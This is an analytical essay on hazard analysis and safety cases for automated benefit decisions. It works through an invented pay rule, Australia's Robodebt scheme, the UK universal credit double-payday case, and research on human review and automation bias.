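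ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm from "functional insufficiencies", which are either gaps in the specification or limits to what the technology can do. An insufficiency may have no effect for a long time until a triggering condition turns it into hazardous behaviour. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its terms describe the agency's pay rule well. The rule's specification is insufficient, and the triggering condition is a month with two paydays.

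Developers who follow ISO 21448 are supposed to keep looking for unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen doubt that this always works before release, because the risk may consist of a great many hazards, each very rare.

Koopman and Widen also discuss harms that don't fit easily into a list of scenarios. One American recall involved a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. They argue that people would probably object to a car designed to break traffic law even if a study found that this reduced rear-end collisions. In San Francisco, the fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents hurt anyone, but a car that stops in an uncertain situation may avoid a crash and still block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen would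 therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, usually including sufficiently low risk.

### Starting from the decision

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed with John Thomas, starts from the harm. It rests on her view that safety depends on how the parts of a system constrain one another. Dobbe (2022) reports in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that Leveson attributes nearly all the serious accidents involving software over about twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She has a stake in this claim because it supports her method, but it also explains the method's purpose. An FMEA team would not count software as having failed if it did exactly what its requirements say.

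*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the four steps of STPA. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. At the agency, the loss is that an entitled claimant can't pay her rent, and the hazard is that the agency has stopped her payment. Analysts then invert the hazard to get a constraint on the system, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does when it applies STPA to advanced AI. Here the constraint is that the agency must not stop the payment of anyone entitled to it.

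The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Policy staff write the income rule that caseworkers follow, and caseworkers decide on payments using the model's recommendations. Information travels back up through wage records, phone calls and appeals. Every controller, whether a person or a program, has a way of making decisions and a representation of what it controls. Leveson calls this representation a process model. A caseworker's process model of a claimant consists mostly of the claimant's wage record.

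The analysts then take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time, or to keep it up for too long or end it too soon. For decisions about stopping a payment, they might write:

- The caseworker stops an entitled claimant's payment in a month with two paydays.
- The caseworker does not restart a payment after the claimant proves that she has lost her job.
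- The caseworker stops a payment before the claimant has received the letter and had time to answer.
- A stop meant for one month is still in force the next.

Finally, the analysts ask how each of these could happen. In the case of the two paydays, the wage record is correct and the caseworker follows the rule, so the analysts have to look further up the diagram. Policy staff wrote the rule without thinking of four-weekly pay. They have kept it because the appeals office restores payments one at a time and never tells them why claimants win. The analysis therefore adds two requirements. The agency must count income over a period that matches the claimant's pay cycle, and the appeals office must report the reasons for successful appeals to the people who write the rules.

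| What goes wrong | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The wage record is out of date | On the list, as a data failure | On the list, as feedback that misleads the caseworker |
| The caseworker confirms without opening the file | On the list, as a human error | On the list, with possible reasons such as too many files |
| The model and the caseworker rely on the same record | Easy to miss, because each step has its own row | Visible in the diagram, where one source feeds both |
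| The rule treats two paydays as a doubled income | Absent, unless the team describes the step by its purpose | On the list, if the analysts judge entitlement independently of the rule |
| Policy staff never learn why claimants win appeals | Absent, because no step has failed | On the list, as missing feedback |

This comparison favors STPA, because the example included the pay rule from the start. As with the agency's top claim, the analysts will notice the rule only if they take "entitled" to mean more than "entitled under the rule". STPA requires them to ask when stopping a payment would be wrong, but someone involved, perhaps a payroll clerk or a former claimant, has to know that some employers pay every four weeks. STPA also has no equivalent of the occurrence score, so it can't support a claim such as "at most 100 claimants a year". An agency with enough time would do both analyses.

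*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) claims that STPA can identify risky AI scenarios that are not obvious. Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and the kind of image generator that some artists use for storyboards. The lead author gathered information from developers and published work, and for the image generators also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The work produced nine control diagrams.

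Some of the findings concern decisions developers make long before anyone uses the system. The team preparing the sepsis data could choose clinical measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection, so the model would partly predict what the doctor already thought. The developers of an image generator might receive the wrong safety requirements, or have too little time to meet them before launch. In all three cases, the analysis found missing feedback between teams, often between those who assembled a dataset and those who later trained a model on it.

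The most common unsafe actions, however, were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that can't release the necessary dose, so much of an STPA list may overlap with what an FMEA would have found. Rismani and colleagues didn't run an FMEA on the same systems or check whether the hazards they listed later occurred. Their conclusion that STPA's concepts apply to AI with few changes is credible, but it remains unclear how much more STPA finds than FMEA. They also note that STPA takes time and expertise, depends on the analysts' values, and represents every relationship as control and feedback, which suits joint decisions and social influence poorly.

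Dobbe applies the same ideas to a real benefits system. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a risk classification system. He argues that the system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for what a wrong accusation does to a family. If it had, he says, the hazards would have emerged naturally. This seems plausible, but hindsight makes such an analysis much easier.

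### Four assumptions behind many safety cases

Many safety cases appear to rest on four assumptions. These are inferred from the methods above and from how organisations usually argue, not taken from any standard, and a given case may make only some of them.

1. Harm is a departure from the specification.
2. If something departs from the specification, a separate safeguard will catch it.
3. Somebody will notice whatever slips through.
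4. If assurance work revealed a danger, the organisation would change its decision.

The agency's safety case makes all four assumptions. The agency defines the model's errors as differences from staff decisions, relies on caseworkers and appeals to correct them, and expects a quarterly report to reveal any that remain. The director's signature is weak evidence that the system is safe unless she would have refused to sign if the results had been bad.

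ISO 26262 defines a hazard in a way that treats harm as a departure from the specification. Much of the later work rejects this idea, including ISO 21448, STPA, Stage 2 of SACE, and the hazard contribution modes. The idea has also influenced AI research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results".

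Raji and Dobbe (2020), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that this definition takes the designer's intentions for granted. The people who control a system choose its aims, sometimes knowing that these conflict with other people's interests. The paper cites the subscribers who sued Netflix for exposing private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. It also argues that some harmful failures are foreseeable. Uber and Tesla were in effect testing unfinished driving systems on public roads, where everyone should have expected mistakes, so the important question was whether the measures around the cars were adequate. Raji and Dobbe want the people a system affects to have a say in its safety requirements.

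The workshop paper is short and discusses only a few chosen cases. They are enough to show that the definition leaves out serious harms, but not how common such harms are. The older definition also has some merit, because engineers need a statement of intent to test against. But it becomes a problem when "safe" comes to mean meeting that statement, because the agency's designers would then not call the supermarket worker's stopped payment an accident.

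Engineers have long been wary of assuming that safeguards are independent. SACE assumes that the ordinary safety process will look for common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several parts fail at once. Smith and colleagues recommend backup components that differ enough from the originals. This advice is mainly about machines, and a person can be independent of the machine and still miss its mistakes.

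In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at her phone. Raji and Dobbe recount the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did. Both the human safeguard and its supervision therefore failed. Dobbe follows Leveson in treating operator error as a product of working conditions. On this view, a safety case that relies on human review should specify how much time reviewers have and what they can see.

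The methods differ most on whether somebody will notice the failures that the analysis missed. According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry in practice presumes that a vehicle is safe when it goes into series production. SACE covers only the work before deployment and leaves later safety management to other guidance. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires performance indicators and feedback from the field, because developers will probably have missed some hazards. It comes closest to rejecting the assumption that somebody will notice these hazards without organised monitoring.

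Dobbe recommends audits, investigations and reporting systems for the same purpose, but notes that staff may not report problems if the form is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear that others will use the report against them. Even willing staff can report only what they recognise as a failure, so a caseworker who has applied the pay rule correctly has nothing to report.

Under SACE, engineers must respond to every hazardous failure they find, for instance by changing the design, restricting its use or adding a safety requirement, and they must repeat the analysis after changing the design. This procedure depends on managers who will pay for the change or accept the delay. Rismani and colleagues say that STPA needs a company culture that values safety, and warn that people could use a poor analysis to justify unsafe choices and reassure outsiders. Dobbe makes a similar point about Boeing,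 which he says responded to competition by bypassing checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's autopilot, even though aviation has a strong reputation for safety.

Both papers therefore say that finding a danger is not enough to change a decision, but they say so only in their advice on culture, not in the steps of the analysis. An analyst at the agency could follow every step of STPA and put the four-weekly pay rule at the top of the list, and the director could still sign.

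## Harm from systems that work as designed

The four-weekly pay rule is invented, but governments have run benefits systems on rules much like it. In Australia, software spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights and calculated debts that many of them did not owe. In Britain, a different system counted two months' wages as one month's for some claimants when payday fell on a weekend. Both systems did essentially what their owners had specified, so neither case fits the assumption that harm comes from departing from the specification.

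### What counts as a routine failure

A routine failure is a wrongful outcome that recurs because the process produces it when run as designed or as staff customarily run it. The definition includes custom because staff may depart from the manual in the same way for years, and their organisation may come to accept this because no disaster has followed. This acceptance is known as the normalisation of deviance. A failure is routine if the same kind of person would suffer the same harm again next month with every machine working and everyone doing the job in the usual way.

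A random fault, such as a letter lost in the post, fails this test because the letters lost next month will be other people's. Independent checks also work well against random faults. If one check misses 1% of them and a second, independent check misses 1% of what reaches it, only one fault in 10,000 gets through. But putting the supermarket worker's file through the same income rule again gives the same answer. An average error rate can hide this difference. A rate of one in 1,000 may mean that everyone runs a small risk, or that one person in 1,000 loses her payment every time.

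A software bug can also harm the same people every month. But a bug, like the faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, makes a program do something its developers didn't intend, so programmers can find it by comparing the program with its specification. The same comparison would reveal no discrepancy in the agency's pay rule.

The sociologist Charles Perrow described another kind of failure in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In some systems, parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand, and events follow too fast for anyone to step in. Several small failures can then combine into a large accident. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even though they are rare. A routine failure also follows from the structure,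 but it happens often and without smaller failures to set it off. Anyone who knows the rule and the claimant's pay dates can predict it on paper.

Routine failures are hardest to distinguish from policies that people merely dislike. "Wrongful" has to refer to a standard outside the procedure, or the pay rule could never be wrongful. The standard may be a law, the facts of the claimant's case, or the organisation's stated purpose for the scheme. In 2020, universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, fell by 63 pence for every pound a claimant earned above any allowance. Reducing benefit as earnings rise is part of the scheme's purpose, though some claimants surely found the reduction harsh. A claimant who loses money because her payday fell on a Saturday has a better complaint, since no purpose of the scheme requires that loss.

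### Robodebt's averaging rule

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, which now pays these benefits. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission into the scheme, and her overview chapter appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt.

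The human services department, which paid the benefits at the time, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. When an employer had reported more income than the recipient had, and the file looked suspicious enough, a compliance officer read it and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer asked the employer for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

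Under the new process, the department sent the recipient the income figure from the tax office and told her to explain the discrepancy online. If she didn't answer, couldn't explain it or agreed with the figure, the software spread the total evenly across the fortnights in the period her employer had reported, which was often the whole financial year. It then recalculated her benefit for each fortnight from this average. If she had received more than the new amount, the department claimed the difference and added a 10% penalty.

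Australian law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, so that people would get help when they had little or no income. The averaging rule replaced that amount with an average that few people had earned.

As a simplified example of the effect, suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing in the next 13. She claims the benefit only while unemployed and reports her income correctly.

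| Each fortnight | In work | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit due and paid | $0 | $600 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the average | $175 | $175 |
| Alleged overpayment | None, as she received no benefit | $425 |

An income of $1,000 would reduce her benefit by half of $850, or $425 a fortnight. Over 13 unemployed fortnights this comes to $5,525, and a 10% penalty would bring the demand to $6,077.50, although she actually owes nothing.

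By the same reasoning, she was entitled to $175 in each fortnight she worked. The department does not pay benefits to people who never claimed them, but even if it deducted those 13 payments from her debt, she would still supposedly owe $3,250.

Averaging sometimes gives the right total. Under these rules, someone who claims throughout the year and earns $900 and $1,100 in alternate fortnights should lose $375 and $475 of benefit. Averaging deducts $425 each fortnight, which adds up to the same amount. Errors arise when income drops below the $150 threshold, when it rises so high that the benefit stops, or when the person claims for only part of the period. These situations are common among people who move in and out of work, who are the people the benefit is mainly for.

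### The recipient had to disprove the debt

The department treated the average as proof of what the person earned unless the recipient produced something better, which often meant payslips up to five years old. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others wouldn't help. The department could have used averages only to choose which files to investigate, which would have done much less damage because an officer would still have had to find out what the person earned.

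Many people never had a real chance to object. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, although former recipients might have moved years earlier. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

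Some people logged on and confirmed the income figure they saw because it was correct for the year. The department hadn't warned them that it would then spread this amount over fortnights when they hadn't worked, which could produce a false debt.

Robodebt also had ordinary bugs. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing these bugs would have left the averaging in place.

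The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government bodies, investigated the scheme and reported in April 2017. He found numerous technical problems but was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts from the information available to it. He also concluded that its business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The finding about accuracy is true in the narrow sense that $5,525 is the right answer in the example above if the system is given a yearly total and told to divide it by 26. The finding about the law was wrong, and the Ombudsman had chosen not to question in his report whether averaging had legal authority. Ministers nevertheless later cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

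### Five years of legal warnings

Lawyers in the social services department, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department's policy staff warned that it did not accord with the legislation and that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, a minute to ministers mentioned that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation would be needed. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way income was assessed would stay the same.

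According to SBS, Holmes said at one hearing that human services had occasionally asked for legal advice on data matching and never got any, while social services had such advice and had not passed it on. But human services staff wrote the February minute, so they knew at least the conclusion of the advice, if not the reasoning. The failure therefore seems to be only partly the missing feedback that an STPA diagram is good at revealing.

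The warnings continued once the scheme was running. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, explained the averaging error to the minister. An in-house lawyer then advised that the department could use averages "as a last resort", but cited no statute or case. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals disagreed and set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned. As at the invented agency, a successful appeal helped only the person who made it. The department obeyed each order and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

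In August 2018 outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the draft was never finished. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion in September 2019. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the tax office's income data. Shortly afterwards it settled a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student, and the Federal Court declared that an averaged income could not establish a debt.

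### Scale and redress

Robodebt affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion, according to Holmes. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three known suicides.

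A first class action ended in 2020 with A$112 million in compensation. The claimants went back to court after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, bringing the compensation to A$587 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that the second settlement was approved in June 2026 and put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that is money the government should never have demanded. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people are to receive compensation and that the government plans a law exempting it from tax and benefit income tests.

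Some recipients probably did owe money. Holmes says nobody knows how many of the debts would have been worth collecting once payslips were available. A routine failure can still produce some correct results, and these can make the failure harder to see.

### Two paydays in one month

Robodebt was unlawful from the start, and some officials had reason to know it. The British case is a clearer example of harm from a system that works as designed, because the software followed the regulations correctly. The facts come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020).

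Universal credit assesses income over a month that starts on the same day of the month as the person's first claim. The software calculates the benefit from the wages their employer reports to the tax authority during that period. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. She earned £472 a month, and her employer paid her on the last working day.

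In 2018, the paydays included Wednesday 28 February and, because of Easter, Thursday 29 March. Both fell in the period ending on 30 March, so the software counted two months' wages in that period and none in the next. For a claimant with these dates, there were four periods in 2018 in which it counted no wages.

A high payment after a low one did not fully make up for it, because claimants could not carry over an unused work allowance. This allowance let parents and people with limited capacity for work keep part of their wages before benefit fell, and was £192 a period for Johnson. In two ordinary periods, she would lose benefit equal to 63% of £280 twice, or £352.80. If two paydays fell in one period and none in the next, she could use only one allowance and would lose 63% of £752, or £473.76. The difference is about £121 each time, or £484 over four such pairs. Johnson told the court that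 she needed the roughly £500 a year she was losing to meet her daughter's basic needs.

The swings themselves also did harm. Claire Woods, another claimant, received £64.91 in benefit for a period with two paydays and £1,281.19 for a period with none. A third claimant, Erin Barrett, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and went to a food bank. The government had introduced universal credit largely to encourage people to work, but Woods turned down a promotion because receiving the higher salary twice in one period would have reduced her benefit to nothing. She also stopped looking for the health service job she needed for her intended career, because the health service pays on the last working day of the month.

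### Why the refusal to fix it was irrational

A lower court had held that the regulations, properly read, allowed the department to move a salary to the period it belonged to. The Court of Appeal disagreed, with some reluctance. The regulations based benefit on the amounts a claimant received in the period, and the software did the same.

The claimants could then win only by showing that the regulations themselves were irrational because they lacked an exception. English law sets a very high threshold for this, and the court had to find that no reasonable minister would have weighed the advantages and disadvantages in this way. The department's barrister conceded that the effect on the claimants was arbitrary and that no policy required it, but argued that other considerations outweighed it.

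One was the need for clear rules. A benefit for people aged 18 and over will always exclude somebody who turns 18 next week, and officials can't reopen every such case. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, accepted this in general but distinguished the case of a regular monthly salary that repeatedly falls into the wrong period on dates anyone can look up. The regulations already contained exceptions for other groups, so one more would not have destroyed their simplicity.

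The department also cited automation in its defence. It had spent £1.3 billion on the system by September 2018. One official said that changing the calculator would add at least many hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost, while another put the minimum at about £7.35 million. Correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. Rose could not accept that the program was incapable of recognising two roughly equal payments near the end of a period and moving the second into the next. She noted that earlier amendments had been made without "fatally upsetting the computer".

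Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* describes the double counting as an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, by CPAG, the charity that represented three of the claimants, attributes the unlawfulness to the design of the legislation. The judgment supports CPAG's explanation, since the program only carried out the regulations. But one of the department's main reasons for not changing the regulations was the cost of changing the program, so the design of the legislation and the design of the program are hard to separate in practice.

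The number of people affected was uncertain. The court mentioned a possible figure of 85,000, while the department referred to "a small minority of claimants" in UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. Both can be true, because the benefit was designed for about 6.5 million households. 85,000 claimants would be about 1.3% of that number, which a manager might consider a fairly good error rate.

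The department did not appeal. UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020), a written answer, reports that by December 2020 the department had new rules for moving monthly earnings into another period. A member of parliament had asked about compensation for past losses, but the answer described what would happen "in future". Some claimants had to keep litigating, and in the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a judge set aside four benefit decisions from 2020 as unlawful.

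Two details limit what follows from the case. In its guidance, the tax authority told employers who paid early to report the contractual payday. Doing so would have prevented the problem for people whose contracts named the last day of the month, so their losses came from how employers customarily operated the system. People whose contracts named the last working day might have lost money anyway. The court also dealt only with monthly salaries, so the invented supermarket worker, who is paid every four weeks, could not simply rely on the judgment.

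### The objection from policy

Someone could accept these facts and still argue that they have nothing to do with safety. Australian officials ignored the law and a British minister made a defective regulation, and courts, parliaments and voters exist to deal with both. A safety engineer has no mandate to decide how much people should receive in benefits. If she could call every unwelcome result a hazard, her safety case would become a political document that nobody could finish. Lord Justice Underhill, who agreed with Rose, made a similar point about judges when he said that designing such a system involves practical and political assessments that a court is not equipped to judge.

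Whether the objection succeeds depends on the top claim. If the agency claims only that its software implements the regulations correctly, the objection is right, and universal credit's double counting would not have contradicted the claim. That claim is worth establishing, but it does not support any conclusion about what happens to claimants. If the agency claims that its process is acceptably safe for the people it decides about, it has to count the harm whether a programmer, a manager or a minister caused it. Even the Ministry of Defence's narrow definition of safety, which covers death and psychological injury but not lost income, would include some of the harm Robodebt caused.

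Making "lawful" the top claim doesn't solve the problem either. It would have caught Robodebt if someone had compared the averaging rule with the statute as well as with the department's business rules. But in the Johnson case, the court found a calculation unlawful even though a regulation prescribed it, so an agency can be wrong about legality even when its software follows its regulations.

The objection is partly right, because no hazard analysis can establish whether 63 pence in the pound is the right reduction. But an analyst can work out who loses, how often and how much, and whether any stated purpose of the scheme requires the loss. The minister can then decide whether to accept it. In the British case, Rose found no evidence in the documents that anyone had raised the early-payday problem with the minister when the department designed the scheme. The later refusal to fix the double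 counting was a policy choice, but the original double counting is hard to defend as one if nobody chose it.

### What a hazard analysis could have found

A fairly simple test would probably have been enough for universal credit. Analysts could have invented claimants with the same wages and children but different claim dates, and run the calculation over a year's calendar. Their yearly benefit should have been almost the same, because the scheme's purpose doesn't depend on the day someone claims. Woods's sister, who also received universal credit, never had the problem because her periods began on the 15th.

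The necessary facts were available. Bank holidays are known years ahead, and a payroll expert told the court that the last working day was by far the most common monthly payday. At a workshop in January 2012, officials designing the system estimated that weekends and bank holidays would affect the timing of 30 million benefit payments a year, and recommended paying early in such cases, "much like in work". They had noticed that employers pay early but apparently did not consider how this would affect the wages used in the calculation. Other officials told the minister that the software might flag large swings in earnings for investigation, but the final system did not include this.

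The department could have measured how often income averaging would go wrong in Robodebt. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, did so in his expert *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% of parents. Income varied widely for most of the others, with more than 80% having periods when their income differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

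These figures somewhat overstate the share of wrong debts because some variations cancel out, as in the example with $900 and $1,100. But many people received benefits for only part of the year, which makes a yearly average less reliable. The hospital scale for failure analysis gives its worst occurrence score to failures in at least 5% of cases, and averaging would almost certainly have failed that often. The safeguard relied on recipients replying, but the pilots had shown that most people did not make contact.

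An FMEA team would have found the error only if it had described the step by its purpose, as "find out what the recipient earned in each fortnight". An STPA team would have asked when claiming a debt would be unsafe, and "when the recipient had no income that fortnight" is an obvious answer. People outside the department could have given that answer too, but the department consulted no outside groups about the scheme's effects. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends consulting frontline staff and advocacy bodies, attaching legal advice to proposals, documenting the assumptions behind savings estimates, and opening business rules to independent experts. These steps would make an averaging rule easier to spot, but that helps only if somebody acts on what the experts and staff report.

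Both problems look more obvious in hindsight than they were, particularly the British one, which someone had to think about payroll and the calendar together to notice. Both cases are well known because they ended in court, so they can show that routine failures may be very large, but not how common such failures are.

Robodebt raises a further difficulty, because its central hazard was in writing before the cabinet approved the scheme. Employing more people would not have been enough either. In 2015, before the online platform existed, staff handled the cases manually, and they too relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not answer.

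## When human review catches errors and when it does not

Despite cases like Robodebt, organisations put a lot of trust in human review, where a person checks an automated recommendation before or after it takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks of AI. When a safety case assumes that a separate safeguard will catch the system's errors, that safeguard is often a human reviewer.

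### What a reviewer needs

The benefits agency's safety case counts on caseworkers to catch at least 80% of the model's wrongful recommendations. They can do this in their daily work only if several things are true of each of them:

- She can see something that shows the recommendation is wrong, such as a recent payslip.
- She has time to look for it.
- She knows enough about benefits to recognise what it means.
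- She has the authority to overrule the model.
- Her manager doesn't make disagreement costly, for instance by counting only how many files she clears.
- She doesn't make the same mistake as the model for the same reason.

The agency's evidence, the exercise with 100 planted errors, tests competence reasonably well but time and incentives less well, because people who know they are taking part in an exercise will probably look harder than they would on a busy Friday. It hardly tests the last condition, because managers can plant only errors they recognise. If managers and caseworkers all learned to count income by calendar month, nobody will plant a file in which that rule gives the wrong answer.

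### Two checks with one cause

Engineers who install a backup pump try to give it a separate power supply, because damage to a shared cable can stop both pumps. This is called a common-cause failure. The agency can have the same kind of failure, because the outdated wage record and the income rule can each mislead both the model and the caseworker.

Suppose the agency checks its model against what claimants are entitled to, counting both payments wrongly continued and payments wrongly stopped, and finds that the model is wrong in 4,000 of 100,000 claims. After more training, caseworkers catch 90% of the errors planted in a new exercise, most of which are obvious, such as a wage with an extra zero. Management concludes that review will leave 400 errors a year.

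Now suppose that half of the 4,000 errors come from a rule that the caseworkers also apply. They catch 90% of the other 2,000, which leaves 200. They catch only 10% of the 2,000 that come from the rule, perhaps because a few caseworkers used to work in payroll, and this leaves 1,800. So 2,000 errors get through, five times as many as management expected. The exercise correctly measured the catch rate for obvious errors, but the catch rate for all errors is 50%.

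In general, review leaves *N* × [(1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) + *s*(1 − *b*)] errors, where *N* is the total number of errors, *s* is the share that comes from the shared rule, *a* is the catch rate for ordinary errors and *b* is the catch rate for errors from the rule. With the agency's catch rates of 90% and 10%, this is *N* × (0.1 + 0.8*s*).

| Share of errors from the shared rule | Errors left after review | Real catch rate |
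|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 90% |
| 10% | 720 | 82% |
| 25% | 1,200 | 70% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 50% |
| 75% | 2,800 | 30% |

Even if the rule causes only a tenth of the errors, almost twice as many get through as management expected. Reliability engineers use a similar quantity, the beta factor, for the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. They can estimate it from records of past breakdowns. The agency has no such records because it can't log errors that nobody has recognised.

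More training would hardly help. If caseworkers caught 99% of the ordinary errors instead of 90%, 1,820 errors would still get through. Adding a second caseworker with the same catch rates would leave 1,640. That figure is optimistic, because the second caseworker will probably miss many of the same errors as the first. Correcting the rule would remove all 2,000 errors that come from it, and 200 others would still get through.

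Review also adds errors. If caseworkers overrule 1% of the 96,000 claims the model gets right, they create 960 new errors. An exercise should therefore include plenty of files in which the recommendation is correct, and someone should count how many of these the caseworkers get wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias may also lead a caseworker to confirm a wrong recommendation even when the file contains evidence against it. For example, she might stop a payment because the model is usually right, despite a letter of dismissal in the file. The term does not cover a caseworker who correctly applies a bad rule. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to studies of aviation.

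The two problems need different remedies. Giving the caseworker more time might reduce automation bias, and so might hiding the recommendation until she has formed her own view. Neither would help with the pay rule, because her own view would match the model's.

Caseworkers can show automation bias without being lazy. The agency's model is right in 96 claims out of 100, so a caseworker who confirms all its decisions is also right 96% of the time, and she clears more files than her careful colleagues. Her record looks excellent unless someone checks the four claims the model got wrong.

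According to the review, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale, and with each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
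|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. If the agency's caseworkers caught errors at the same rate, they would miss 2,180 of the 4,000, even without a shared rule. This is only an illustration, since mammograms differ from benefit files, but it suggests that automation bias alone could do as much damage as the shared rule.

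The study included only 27 radiologists, and the researchers had made up the AI product. Its suggestions were wrong in nearly a third of the later cases, probably much more often than in most systems that organisations use. It is hard to tell which way this affects the result. People may become suspicious of a product that is often wrong, while they get little practice in disagreeing with one that rarely is.

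*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a larger simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. An organisation therefore can't predict how many of the machine's errors its reviewers will catch by testing them without it, because those errors may make their judgment worse.

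The same article reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't consistently help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. At the agency, the model's explanation might be that the claimant's March income was above the limit. This is true of the supermarket worker with two paydays in March, and it makes the stop look justified.

Combining people with AI can also improve decisions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases significantly better when they had a list of possible diagnoses from a language model, but specialists did not improve. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and having the model reason further did not restore it.

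This is good evidence that AI can help people who know less than it does, but a safety case usually needs evidence that people improve on the AI. To test that, researchers have to compare the model alone with a person using the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, that allows a rough comparison. Fifty physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only the usual resources had 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with the usual resources.

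The physicians gained almost nothing from using a model that was better at diagnosis than they were. However, they weren't there to check its work, and the model is now well out of date. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which physicians improved modestly with AI assistance, and other work suggesting that the benefits are larger when physicians receive training in AI or when the AI is part of a collaborative workflow. The paper's own trial of a live, voice-based assistant found signs of overreliance.

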